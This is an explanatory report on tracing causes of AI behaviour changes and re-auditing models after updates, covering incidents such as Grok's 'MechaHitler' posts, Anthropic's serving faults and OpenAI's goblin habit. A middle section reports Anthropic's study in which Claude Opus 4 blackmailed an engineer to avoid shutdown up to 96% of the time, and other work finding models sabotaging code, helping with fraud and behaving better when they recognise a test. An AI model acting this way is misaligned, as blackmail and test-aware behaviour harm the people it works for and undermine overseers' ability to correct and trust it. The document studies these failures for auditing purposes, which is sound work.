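Ablation is easiest with lines of a prompt, because removing one takes seconds and doesn't change the weights. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced this to a code change on the night of 7 July that brought back discarded instructions for 16 hours. Through ablations, xAI narrowed the cause down to three lines, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that the lines led Grok to put engagement above its values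 and to echo hate speech already in a thread.

This is better evidence than a rollback provides, but xAI gave no failure rates and did not say whether one line was enough to cause the replies. A week later, the name reappeared when Grok 4 was asked for its surname. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the model searched the web and found the viral meme about MechaHitler. Deleting the three lines could not prevent this, because the first incident had already put the meme on the web.

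Three faults in Anthropic's serving software overlapped in August and September 2025, according to the company's report *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The first fault at first sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for very long inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests raised this share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. The second fault put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third could make the software drop the most probable next token. Each affected different models and platforms at different rates, so the complaints pointed to no single cause. Anthropic's tests missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

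Anthropic had unusually direct evidence for the third fault. Its engineers wrote a short program that triggered the error on Google's TPU chips but gave correct results on ordinary processors. They had already misdiagnosed this fault once. In December 2024 they noticed that the most probable token occasionally vanished, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to two parts of the calculation that used different numerical precision, corrected that, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a second error, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, and this error now reached users.

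Anthropic could not reproduce the third fault on Sonnet 4 and reverted the code there as a precaution. It fixed the other two faults in the same weeks, so even if complaints about Sonnet 4 then stopped, this would not show that the third fault had caused them.

### Retraining without a suspected ingredient

To test a suspected cause in training, the provider has to retrain the model without it and keep everything else the same. This requires the training data, the code, a copy of the weights saved before the suspected step, and a lot of computing power. Ideally the two models would differ only in the suspected cause, but they also differ by chance, like the twin image networks of Yan and colleagues, so a careful study trains several copies of each. Because retraining is expensive, researchers often use smaller models or a short period of extra training, and their results may not hold for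 the full product.

Anthropic published a study of this kind after a failure disappeared from its tests. In the test scenario, a model learns that a company is about to shut it down and that the engineer in charge is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, and no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so, according to a passage from Anthropic that skybrian quotes in *Teaching Claude why*.

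*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) considers three explanations for the original failure. Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have rewarded the behaviour by accident, training for other skills might have produced it as a side effect, or the safety training might have had a gap. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of chats without tools, so a model acting on its own with access to email might have fallen back on what it had learned from the internet, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. The paper attributes the failure largely to this gap.

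Several experiments support these explanations. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, as we would expect if safety training had tied good behaviour to the Claude character. Adding unused tools and more varied system prompts to the safety training made misbehaviour fall faster. Training on invented documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, along with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not designed to target blackmail.

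Their case against the other two explanations is weaker. It rests partly on the finding that models kept improving during reinforcement learning, but that run used only harmlessness tasks, so it could hardly have revealed harm from training for other skills.

The study gives stronger evidence about what lowers the rate than about why it was high. Averaged over three scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well lowered this only to 15%, but when the example answers also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of chats, in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked at least as well. When Kutasov and colleagues made these chats without the step in which Claude revises each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate was 19%. Leaving out a step that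 revises the questions gave a rate of 2%, within the margin of error of the full process. The models had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the scenarios, so they could not have read about them during that training.

The experiments also showed that a released model's improvement was narrow. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on imitations of the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which was never trained on the imitations.

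These results don't show how much each method contributed to the decline in the released models. Opus 4.5 received the methods together with other improvements to its data and rewards, and Anthropic reports no version of it that lacked just one of them. The results also don't prove that a gap in safety training caused the blackmail, since better examples might reduce blackmail even if the gap didn't cause it. If the gap was the cause, other failures should remain wherever safety training is still limited. Lynch and colleagues found four further kinds of failure in newer models from several developers, including sabotage of code and help with fraud. This fits the prediction, but nobody has shown that the safety training of those models was limited in those areas.

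### Tracing behaviour to training data

Retraining requires a suspect. Training-data attribution looks for one by ranking training examples according to how much each contributed to an answer. It needs the model, its training data and some examples of the failure. A common approach uses gradients. The gradient of a text lists, for every weight, in which direction and how strongly a small change would make that text more likely. Multiplying the gradients of two texts weight by weight and adding up the products gives a score:

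influence of training example z on answer y ≈ sum over all weights of (gradient for z × gradient for y).

A high score means that training on z pushed the weights in a direction that also made y more likely. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) explains that this method works poorly in large models because the effect of one example is spread over so many weights that noise hides it. The paper proposes using gradients of the model's activations instead.

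Even a good ranking of training data identifies only possible causes, and someone still has to retrain without that data to test them. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) ran this test on OLMo 2 7B, an open model that complies with some harmful requests when a distracting addition follows them. The researchers ranked 378,341 pairs of better and worse answers from the model's post-training, changed the data based on the ranking, and retrained from the snapshot before that stage. Ranking the pairs cost about $320 with gradients, $500 with a language model as judge, and $30 with a method that looks for a direction in the model's activations. The researchers write that they chose OLMo because no other recent and competitive open model comes with the data, code and intermediate snapshots needed for such a test.

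Reinforcement learning makes the cause harder to find because the model writes its own practice answers as it trains. Removing one answer would change the ones the model wrote afterwards, so a provider can't simply delete an example from a fixed list and train again. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) examines this problem.

OpenAI's search for the source of its goblins led to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the launch of GPT-5.1 the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. The first clue to the cause came with GPT-5.4. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblins. Per response, goblins were therefore about 78 times as common there as elsewhere:

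(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78.

The Nerdy personality's system prompt asked for playful language, and OpenAI had used a special reward to train the model in that style. When OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without creature words, the reward tended to favour the answers with them in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI also tracked how often the words appeared during training and found that their use increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. It concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training beyond that personality, and that reusing the model's own answers as training examples could have reinforced it.

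The explanation is plausible and unusually detailed, but something else in the same training run could also have increased goblin mentions both with and without the prompt. Retraining without the Nerdy reward would distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI reports no such run. The drop in goblin mentions in March 2026 doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality that month, and most of the mentions came from it, so they would have dropped sharply regardless of what had caused the habit.

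GPT-5.5 never had the personality but still used the words more than GPT-5.4. This fits OpenAI's account, because GPT-5.5's training had started before anyone found the cause. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data, so a decline in later models would not show which measure had worked.

### Comparing two versions for unknown differences

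These methods start from a failure that somebody has noticed. Model diffing instead compares two versions of a model to look for any systematic difference, including those nobody thought to test for.

The least demanding approach compares only the models' answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, sent 1,000 real users' prompts to two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A language model described how each pair of answers differed, and software grouped the descriptions into hypotheses, which the researchers checked on 500 other prompts. The newer preview used tables in 13.9% of answers, up from 0.7%, a change the researchers call previously undocumented. But when they tried the method on a model trained to assume its user was a woman, it missed the assumption completely, because the assumption never showed in the answers.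 They do not think the method is ready to serve as an audit on its own.

A provider can apply the same idea to real conversations. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) describes how models at OpenAI read ChatGPT conversations in which users had become unhappier. The models rediscovered known differences between versions, such as that GPT-5 had a less colloquial tone and made fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o.

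Another approach uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives every possible next token, which can reveal a change even if it hardly affects the answers. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, ran an original model and its fine-tuned version on ordinary web text and counted which tokens most often got a higher score from the fine-tuned version. A model trained on false facts about baking and programming gave higher scores to words such as "cake" and "culinary" in unrelated text. The method pointed to about a third of the biases that had been deliberately implanted in models. It requires both versions to divide text into the same tokens. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) uses logits to recover passages of the training text word for word, including the names of invented people. This fails if a provider reveals only the scores of the few most probable tokens, or no scores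 at all.

Comparing the internals takes both sets of weights. For each token, a model computes thousands of activations. Many researchers assume that concepts correspond to directions in this space of numbers and that the activations at any moment are roughly a sum of a few such directions, called features. A crosscoder is a separate network that learns one dictionary of features for two models. It reads both models' activations on the same text and has to rebuild both from the same few features:

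old activations ≈ sum of (strength of each feature × its direction in the old model)

new activations ≈ sum of (strength of each feature × its direction in the new model).

The strengths are the same in both lines, but every feature has a separate direction for each model. If a direction has a length of 3 in the new model and 0.1 in the old one, the crosscoder uses the feature almost only for the new model. The usual measure is

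share in the new model = new length ÷ (new length + old length),

which here is 3 ÷ 3.1, or 97%. Researchers read the texts that activate the feature most to guess what it stands for. Then they add it to the model's activations or subtract it, which is called steering, to see whether the behaviour changes.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved part of the dictionary for each model and compared models from different developers. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, they found a feature they had not known about, which controls refusals on copyright grounds. Subtracting it stopped the refusals, and adding it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. But most features that the crosscoder assigned to only one model did not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour, and some of the interesting features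 appeared in only two of three training runs with different random starts. In preliminary experiments, the method also worked poorly when one model was a fine-tuned version of the other, as in many updates.

A crosscoder can also show differences that aren't there. Fine-tuning may rotate a feature's direction, so that an old feature looks like a new one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore treats features found in only one model as hypotheses, and adds that a feature's apparent absence from the old model doesn't show that the old model lacked the concept. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test on artificial data with known features. With 1,024 dictionary entries for 700 true features, features exclusive to one model appeared far more active than shared ones. This gap disappeared with 4,096 entries for 450 features. So some apparent differences between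 models may come from how researchers trained the crosscoder.

Even a real difference between the old and new models doesn't show what in training caused it. Suppose a crosscoder finds that only the pharmacy's new model has a feature for asking about other medicines, and suppressing that feature returns the failure rate to 6%. The supplier then knows how the new model avoids the failure, but not which part of training produced the feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where their features come from.

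### How well the causes are established

The table compares the five investigations by what their published accounts contain.

| Investigation | Restoring the cause | Removing it alone | Testing a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | No test reported | Rollback of the whole update | None reported |
| Grok's posts | No figures | Ablations of prompt lines, without figures | None reported |
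| Claude serving faults | Short program reproduces one of the three | Separate repair for each fault | Third fault suspected on Sonnet 4 but not reproduced |
| Goblins | No retraining reported | Reward and training data changed together | Goblins also increased without the Nerdy prompt |
| Blackmail | Leaving out one step of the new training raised the rate to 19% | Separate training changes, on experimental models | More misbehaviour when the AI had another name |

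The evidence tends to be weaker when the experiment takes more time and money. An engineer can rerun a faulty program within minutes, but retraining a large model without one of its rewards can take weeks and a lot of money. xAI is the exception, since it had the cheapest experiment to run but published no numbers from it.

Outsiders can check very little of this. xAI quoted the three lines, so anyone who can still call the same model could add them to a system prompt and count the bad replies. To check the explanations for GPT-4o or the goblins, they would need OpenAI's training data, its reward signals and a snapshot of the model from before the suspected step. Providers also decide which experiments to publish, and the cause that would suit them best is a limited fault they have already fixed.

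A supplier that claims to know the cause of a change could let an auditor test the claim without handing over any weights. The pharmacy's supplier could give the auditor two temporary identifiers, one for the old version with only the suspected line removed and one for the new version with the line put back. If the supplier is right, the first will fail on about 4% of the auditor's thousand requests and the second on about 6%.

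## How much evidence about the old version supports the new one

Few auditors will get such an experiment. Most have a finding about the old version, a new version the supplier believes is better, and no access to anything in between. Some of their earlier work remains valid after any update. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that auditors need to revisit only the parts of an evaluation that an update affects. The pharmacy's auditor can keep the definition of a failure and the grading rules, but needs new evidence about the answers if the model has changed materially.

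According to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021), the safety standard IEC 61508 accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. The paper considers this too strict because a small change rarely ruins a system, so the old record is still relevant, though slightly less so. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a study of self-driving vehicles, also objects to all-or-nothing rules and gives the old evidence a reduced weight. With a weight of one half, for example, 300 old conversations would count as 150, but it is difficult to justify a particular weight.

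### Two beliefs and a subtraction

Suppose the old assistant never recommended a dangerous dose in 3,000 test conversations, and the auditor is 95% confident that it recommends one in fewer than 0.1% of conversations. The supplier then replaces the model, and the auditor is 90% confident that the new version is no worse. How confident can the auditor be that the new version's rate is also below 0.1%?

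If both beliefs are true, it does. The first has a 5% chance of being false and the second a 10% chance. In the worst case the two are never false together, so the chances add up:

guaranteed confidence = 100% − 5% − 10% = 85%.

The right figure may be higher than 85%, because the two doubts may overlap and because a version that is worse than the old one may still meet the limit. But nothing the auditor has said rules out 85%. Assuming the two beliefs are independent would raise the guarantee only to 85.5%.

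Doubt accumulates with each update. If the auditor is 90% confident about each one, the guaranteed confidence falls to 75% after the second update and 65% after the third. DeepSeek put out ten documented releases under one name in nineteen months, or nine updates, so an audit of the first release would guarantee only 5% confidence in the last.

### Assuming the worst

The subtraction leaves out any tests of the new version, but Bayesian inference can include them. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and revises it using the test results. However, few auditors could justify a complete prior for one system, let alone for two related ones.

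Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs, such as the two above. Many priors will agree with these beliefs, so the method finds the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion given the test results, and the assessor reports that conclusion. As Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, this prior isn't what the assessor believes. It also depends on the claim, so the least favourable prior for an upper limit on the failure rate may differ from the one for a run of future successes. The more beliefs the assessor can justify, the closer the result comes to that of ordinary Bayesian inference.

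*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to a new system that its assessor thinks is better than the old one. A typical case is the emergency shutdown software of a nuclear reactor. In one example, the assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails on at most 0.1% of demands, and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. The table shows the highest failure rate the assessor may have to expect from the new system.

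| Tests of the new system, all passed | Worst-case expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

Before any tests, the subtraction gives at least 89% confidence that the new system fails no more than 0.1% of the time, but the remaining 11% could all be the probability that it fails every time. Ten successful tests make that very unlikely, so the expected failure rate drops sharply. Further tests hardly help, and no number of them can bring the worst-case expected rate below 0.1%, because the assessor has claimed only that the old system probably fails at most 0.1% of the time and that the new one is probably no worse. Both could fail exactly 0.1% of the time, and the least favourable prior gives no weight to any lower rate.

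To get below this floor, the assessor has to say how likely the old system is to be much better than the limit. If there is a 50% chance that it never fails, the worst case after 10,000 successful tests falls to 0.0037%. That belief may be reasonable for a short shutdown program, but it is hard to justify for a language model that draws its words at random. An AI auditor would need a detailed estimate of the old model's failure rate instead.

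Even then, modest doubt about the update can add more tests than the old evidence saves. In another example, the assessor has a complete prior for the old system and is 90% confident that the new one is no worse. Supporting a failure rate of about 0.011% then takes 100,000 successful tests, whereas a standard calculation that ignores the old system requires about 40,000. If the assessor is 99% confident, 100,000 tests support a failure rate that would take about 117,000 under the standard calculation. With complete confidence, that figure rises to 175,000. The comparison is rough because the assessor's method gives an expected failure rate, while the standard calculation gives an upper limit with 99% confidence.

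Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old system's prior for the new one and then updating it with new tests, even though this looks cautious when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. Suppose the old assistant gave dangerous doses in either 2% or 0.1% of conversations, with equal probability, and the new version has given none in 300 test conversations. If the update changed nothing, a 2% rate would almost certainly have produced a failure in those tests, so the expected rate is 0.11%. But the update may have cut a 2% rate to 0.4% while leaving a 0.1% rate unchanged. A version with a 0.4% rate would pass all 300 tests about 30% of the time, so the expected rate is then 0.19%. An assessor who uses the old prior can therefore be too optimistic even if the update can only improve the system.

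### What a known cause is worth

The auditor needs a basis for holding this belief at 90%, but Littlewood and colleagues knew of no one in industry who had put a number on it. They argue that programmers fixing ordinary bugs improve a program more often than they harm it, so 50% would be a cautious choice. Subtracting the 5% doubt about the old version leaves only 45% guaranteed confidence in the new one.

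Knowing what changed can justify more confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Salako and colleagues describe a case where engineers change the old system only by removing some known defects. The remaining doubt depends on how often similar repairs have made systems worse. The argument is stronger if engineers only add an independent safety monitor. The new system can then fail only where the old one also failed, so its failure rate can't be higher, whatever the two rates are, unless the monitor itself causes failures. A general belief that the developer now uses better methods is weaker support, because good methods occasionally produce a poor system.

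The pharmacy's supplier could use the monitor argument if it left the model alone and added a filter that catches dangerous doses. The argument wouldn't work for a retrained model, which will probably fail on some requests that the old one handled well. A confirmed cause helps there, but it explains only why some failures disappeared. The supplier also has to show that the rest of the update did no harm, because a new language model is rarely identical to the old one except for the repair. A track record of earlier updates would help too. In Queen and Zou's study, only three of fifty effects grew stronger, but that is weak grounds for 94% confidence in one supplier's next update, because the study followed well-known failures over several years and many developers.

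The benefit of a known cause can be expressed in tests saved. Suppose the pharmacy wants 95% confidence that the new version gives dangerous doses in less than 1% of conversations, a looser limit than the 0.1% the auditor set for the old one. Let g be the guaranteed confidence that the new version is below 0.1%. The least favourable prior puts that share of the probability at exactly 0.1% and the rest just above 1%. After n conversations without a dangerous dose,

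confidence = g × 0.999ⁿ ÷ (g × 0.999ⁿ + (1 − g) × 0.99ⁿ).

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Guaranteed confidence g | Clean conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 348 |
| 90% | 85% | 134 |
| 99% | 94% | 22 |

If the auditor ignored the old version, the usual bound of 3 ÷ n would require about 300 conversations. A well-supported cause that raises the confidence from 90% to 99% therefore saves over a hundred conversations, while relying on a weak belief in improvement is worse than starting afresh. Fresh tests can replace the second belief entirely, and the pharmacy can manage the number required. The saving depends on the looser limit. If the pharmacy set the limit at 0.1%, the least favourable prior would place the doubt just above 0.1%, where tests can't tell it from an acceptable rate, and the guarantee would stay at 85%.

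A very good old record can count against the new version. Salako and colleagues consider a self-driving vehicle that moves to a second city. Up to a point, more miles without a fatality in the first city reduce the number needed in the second. Beyond that point the number rises, because the assessor's stated beliefs allow for a vehicle that does badly in the second city precisely when it is excellent in the first. The researchers expect readers to find this absurd, and they treat such a result as a reason to look for a mistake or for something the assessor knows but hasn't stated.

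### Clearing updates in advance

An auditor might also try to decide before an update which changes would be acceptable. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, develop a theory of such audits, mainly for a measure of fairness called statistical parity:

gap = size of the difference between two groups' shares of positive decisions.

The owner gives the auditor a random sample of cases with the current model's decisions. The owner also declares a class of models, such as a set of neural networks, and may choose any model in it as the update. An update preserves the audited property if the new model's gap is within a tolerance ε of the old model's gap, or of the gap closest to it among models in the class. A weak audit has to find one such model, and a strong audit has to find all of them. An earlier method, by Yan and Zhang in 2022, allowed only updates that left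 the decisions on the audited cases unchanged. Ajarra and Basu argue that this practically freezes the model.

An update can preserve the gap in approval rates between two groups while changing the rates themselves or which group is favored. A bank that approves loans for 40% of men and 30% of women could switch to 20% and 10%, or to 30% and 40%, and the gap would still be ten points. If the old model was unfair, an update that preserves the gap is just as unfair.

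For a class of N models and a probability δ of a wrong result, the sample size that is enough for a weak audit is of the order of

(18 ÷ ε²) × ln(8N ÷ δ).

With a tolerance of five points, a 5% chance of error and 1,000 candidate models, this comes to about 86,000 cases. A million candidates would need only about 136,000, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For infinite classes of models, the theory replaces the number of models with the "SP dimension", which reflects how many different patterns of treatment the class can produce across the two groups. A weak audit is possible only if this dimension is finite.

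If the owner may switch to any model, no sample is large enough. For any finite set of audited cases, some possible model agrees with the old one on all of them and behaves differently everywhere else. The formal result covers every class of models with an infinite VC dimension, meaning that the models can sort arbitrarily large sets of cases in every possible way. The result does not strictly apply to real models, which have a finite number of weights, but the required sample still grows at least in proportion to the SP dimension. If a language model's SP dimension were close to its billions of weights, a five-point tolerance could require hundreds of billions of cases.

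Ajarra and Basu suggest language models as a future application. In their experiments, they replaced a simple classifier with a small neural network or a random forest (a collection of decision trees) on two public datasets. With 1,000 labelled cases, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 percentage points on criminal justice records and 0.8 points on student records, both above their half-point tolerance.

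An auditor who waits for the update needs much less data. About 770 fresh cases from each group are enough to estimate the new model's gap to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, and the owner doesn't have to declare anything. This works even for an unrestricted update, because the model is already fixed when the auditor draws the cases, but the result applies only to that model.

### Whether the auditor needs a cause

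Those who say that a fresh test is enough argue mainly that if the auditor draws requests at random from real use and the new version rarely fails on them, it rarely fails in real use, whatever the reason. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes this kind of acceptance testing from debug testing, which looks for failures so that engineers can remove their causes.

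Removing causes of failure can have little effect on the failure rate. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years on average. Removing a hundred such faults prevents one failure every fifty years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years. A supplier could therefore understand and repair a hundred faults without its customers noticing any difference.

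The other side replies that a test covers only the conditions it samples. In one evaluation that Zhao describes, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another, so its apparent reliability depended heavily on the assumed mix of questions. Sclar and colleagues found that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model, could differ by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. An auditor who knows why a failure rate fell has some idea which untested conditions to worry about.

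A better sample would answer much of this objection, but sometimes a good sample is impossible. Attackers choose wording that no past traffic contains, and a model may detect that it is being tested. Other failures are too rare to test for. To show that a failure occurs less than once in a million conversations, the auditor would need about three million conversations without that failure, for every version. In these cases, claims that tests can't support need a known cause or other evidence about how the system works. Zhao likewise says that claims about reliability don't replace separate arguments about safety and security.

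People who want a known cause also worry that a supplier that doesn't know which change lowered the failure rate may accidentally reverse it in the next update. Anthropic's engineers made a similar mistake when they corrected one serving fault and removed the workaround that had been hiding another. This supports the worry, but it also shows that knowing one cause can give false confidence. Testing the new version with a test that could detect the hidden fault would have protected users whether or not the engineers knew the cause.

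An auditor who properly tests every version will notice when an unexplained repair stops working, though perhaps only after customers have encountered the failure. If the auditor tests only once a year, they have to rely on beliefs about all the updates in between, and knowing why the repair worked helps a lot. Frequent testing raises a statistical problem. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) points out, in discussing robots that keep improving themselves, that repeated selection among updates requires control of statistical errors, just as tracking many metrics does. The auditor therefore needs new test cases that played no part in the selection.

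Auditors can make claims about one fixed version, in conditions they can sample, without knowing why the update lowered the failure rate. The cause becomes important when a claim extends to other conditions or later versions.

### The comparison with medicine

People who think a test is enough often point to medicine. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although researchers still debate how it works. Trials showed that it helps, and few patients would want to wait for a full explanation.

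The comparison with drugs supports testing, but it depends on the drug staying the same. A lithium tablet sold today contains the same active ingredient as those in the trials, so the trials remain evidence about it. A model can change while keeping the same identifier, so a test in June describes July's system only if nobody has changed anything that matters. Some models also behave better when they recognise a test, which a drug can't do. Medicine has untested conditions too, since a trial without pregnant women can't establish that a drug is safe for them.

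Medical devices, which manufacturers do revise, are a closer parallel. Littlewood and colleagues mention 510(k), a simplified US approval route in which a manufacturer must show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. They see this as an informal version of the belief that the new system is no worse than the old one. The old device's record supports the new one only because the manufacturer has to justify the link between them. To have its product treated like a drug instead, a model supplier would have to freeze the weights, system prompt, filters and settings, and rename the system whenever it changed any of them.

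## How outsiders re-test a deployed system after an update

Few suppliers freeze and rename their systems in this way, so outsiders have to notice when a system changes and test it again. Auditors were doing this before ChatGPT existed, and one early case shows what a repeated test can establish and what it leaves unresolved.

### The Gender Shades re-test

Early in 2018, an audit called Gender Shades found that commercial services for guessing a person's gender from a photograph made many more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on other people. Joy Buolamwini, who led the audit, sent the results to the three companies tested, IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Megvii. That August, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, and also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

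All three original companies had released new versions within seven months. According to *Actionable Auditing*, their error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women fell from 34.7% to 16.5%, based on accuracy figures in Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy*. Amazon's error rate was 31.4% for darker-skinned women and 8.7% overall, and Kairos's was 22.5% for darker-skinned women and 6.6% overall. Eticas Foundation's *Gender and racial bias across facial recognition systems* reports that Microsoft, IBM and Megvii promised to improve their software, while Amazon disputed the criticism.

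Drops of this size are hard to explain by chance, and using the same photographs made the comparison fair. But the companies had seven months to work on a test they knew about, and either a general repair or a narrow patch would have lowered the error rate on those photographs. Telling the two apart would have required testing on photographs the companies had not seen.

The results for Amazon and Kairos don't show whether the publicity caused the improvement. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was still close to IBM's old one, so industry-wide progress had evidently not solved the problem everywhere. But Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier measurement for either company, so they couldn't tell whether Amazon had improved by 20 points over the same months or not at all.

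Although no one knew what had caused the large improvements found in the re-test, Buolamwini pointed out that they refuted the suggestion that the problem was due to physics. But lower error rates in classifying gender don't show how well the same companies' products perform other tasks, or whether they have improved at them. Amazon's service, for example, also matches faces against a database, and in a separate test by the American Civil Liberties Union it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots.

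### Preparing for the re-test

An auditor can close most of these gaps by keeping detailed records during the original audit. The pharmacy's auditor should record the model identifier, any snapshot name in the responses, the date and time of each request, the system prompt, and every setting, including those left at their defaults. The auditor should also record which company's service they called, from what kind of account, and whether they called it directly or through an intermediary.

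The auditor should keep the exact text of the prompts and answers, including refusals, error messages and answers that break off. If the grader changes before the re-test, the old answers will have to be graded again, which can't be done from a spreadsheet of passes and failures.

An auditor who writes more requests than the audit needs can also check whether the supplier has trained on the published ones. Suppose the auditor writes 2,000 requests, splits them randomly in half, runs both halves on the old assistant and publishes only one. If the failure rate later falls from 6% to 2% on the published half but only from 6% to 5% on the other, the supplier has probably trained on the published requests. The supplier also receives the unpublished requests when the auditor runs them, so the auditor needs an account whose traffic the supplier has agreed not to use for training.

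*RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, recommends testing every update on a fixed set of requests and on a new set of different requests. The fixed set shows whether the old failures remain, and the new set shows whether any improvement extends to other requests.

The auditor should publish the decision rule before seeing any results from the new version. The rule should specify which failure counts, how many requests the auditor will send, how to treat malformed answers, and what difference would count as an improvement, a decline or an inconclusive result. If some prompts must stay secret, the auditor can publish a hash of the prompt file, which is a short code computed from its contents. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash to check that nobody has altered the prompts.

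### Running the old and new versions together

If the supplier still serves the old version, the auditor should send each request to both versions within the same few hours and in random order. Server load, the grader and the auditor's own software will then affect both versions about equally, so the auditor can compare the paired results.

An auditor should rerun the original test unchanged, even after finding flaws in it. If the scoring is flawed, as in the GPT-4 coding test that failed programs over formatting marks, the auditor should report the result under the old scoring, then correct the scoring and apply it to both the old and new versions' answers. If only the new version's answers were rescored, a difference in results could come from the change in the model or the change in scoring.

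If the old version is no longer available, a comparison system that the update did not touch can help to detect changes in the test. Suppose that between June and July the pharmacy assistant's failure rate falls from 6% to 4%, and that of an unrelated model on the same requests falls from 5% to 4%. If nobody has changed the unrelated model, its drop must come from chance or from something in the test, such as a more lenient grader. The estimated effect of the update is then

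(6 − 4) − (5 − 4) = 1 percentage point.

This correction makes the estimate less precise because the comparison has its own random error. If each drop has a standard error of 0.7 points, as in the worked example, the difference between them has a standard error of about 1.0. The 95% interval then runs from about −0.9 to 2.9 points, so the auditor can no longer say that the update helped. Measuring the comparison system on several thousand requests would bring the interval closer to its original width.

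The comparison system also has to stay the same, and few hosted models come with that guarantee. The safest choice is an open-weight model that the auditor downloads once and runs on the same hardware and software each time.

### When the old version is gone

Providers sometimes retire old versions that auditors later need again. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) studied texts from five OpenAI models, four of which OpenAI had retired in January 2024. Anyone with the saved texts can still grade them or measure something new about them, but no one can collect new responses from the four retired models.

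The pharmacy's auditor would be in the same position. The auditor could still use saved answers to compare the two versions request by request, but couldn't add prompts to the comparison, measure how often the old version would have repeated each failure, or run it under the new conditions. A fresh test would still measure the new version's failure rate, but the size of the improvement would be uncertain.

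Another company may still host the old model, particularly if its weights are public. Hosts sometimes alter the models they serve, so the auditor should check the hosted copy's answers against the saved ones before relying on it. The risk is greater with unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that, on mathematics and science tests, answers from one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini were statistically distinguishable from those of the official models. It adds that passing such a comparison doesn't prove that a reseller is faithfully serving the official model, because the comparison covers only the answers sampled.

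### The app and the programming interface

Most auditors prefer the API because they can choose the model snapshot and settings and send thousands of requests automatically. But most people use the app, which adds the provider's system prompt and may add stored memories, filters and routing. Since consumer apps typically don't name a dated snapshot, an auditor can't be sure that the app and the API run the same model.

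*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* lists three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached Grok's users on X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. An auditor who tested Grok through the API with a separate system prompt would probably have missed all three.

Testing an app is slow. The auditor should use a new account with memory switched off, start a new conversation for each request, and record the subscription plan, country and app version. These tests are often too small to be conclusive. Suppose the failure rate is 4% in tests through the interface, and the auditor finds one failure in 100 conversations with the app. If the app's true rate were also 4%, the auditor would still find one failure or none about 9% of the time.

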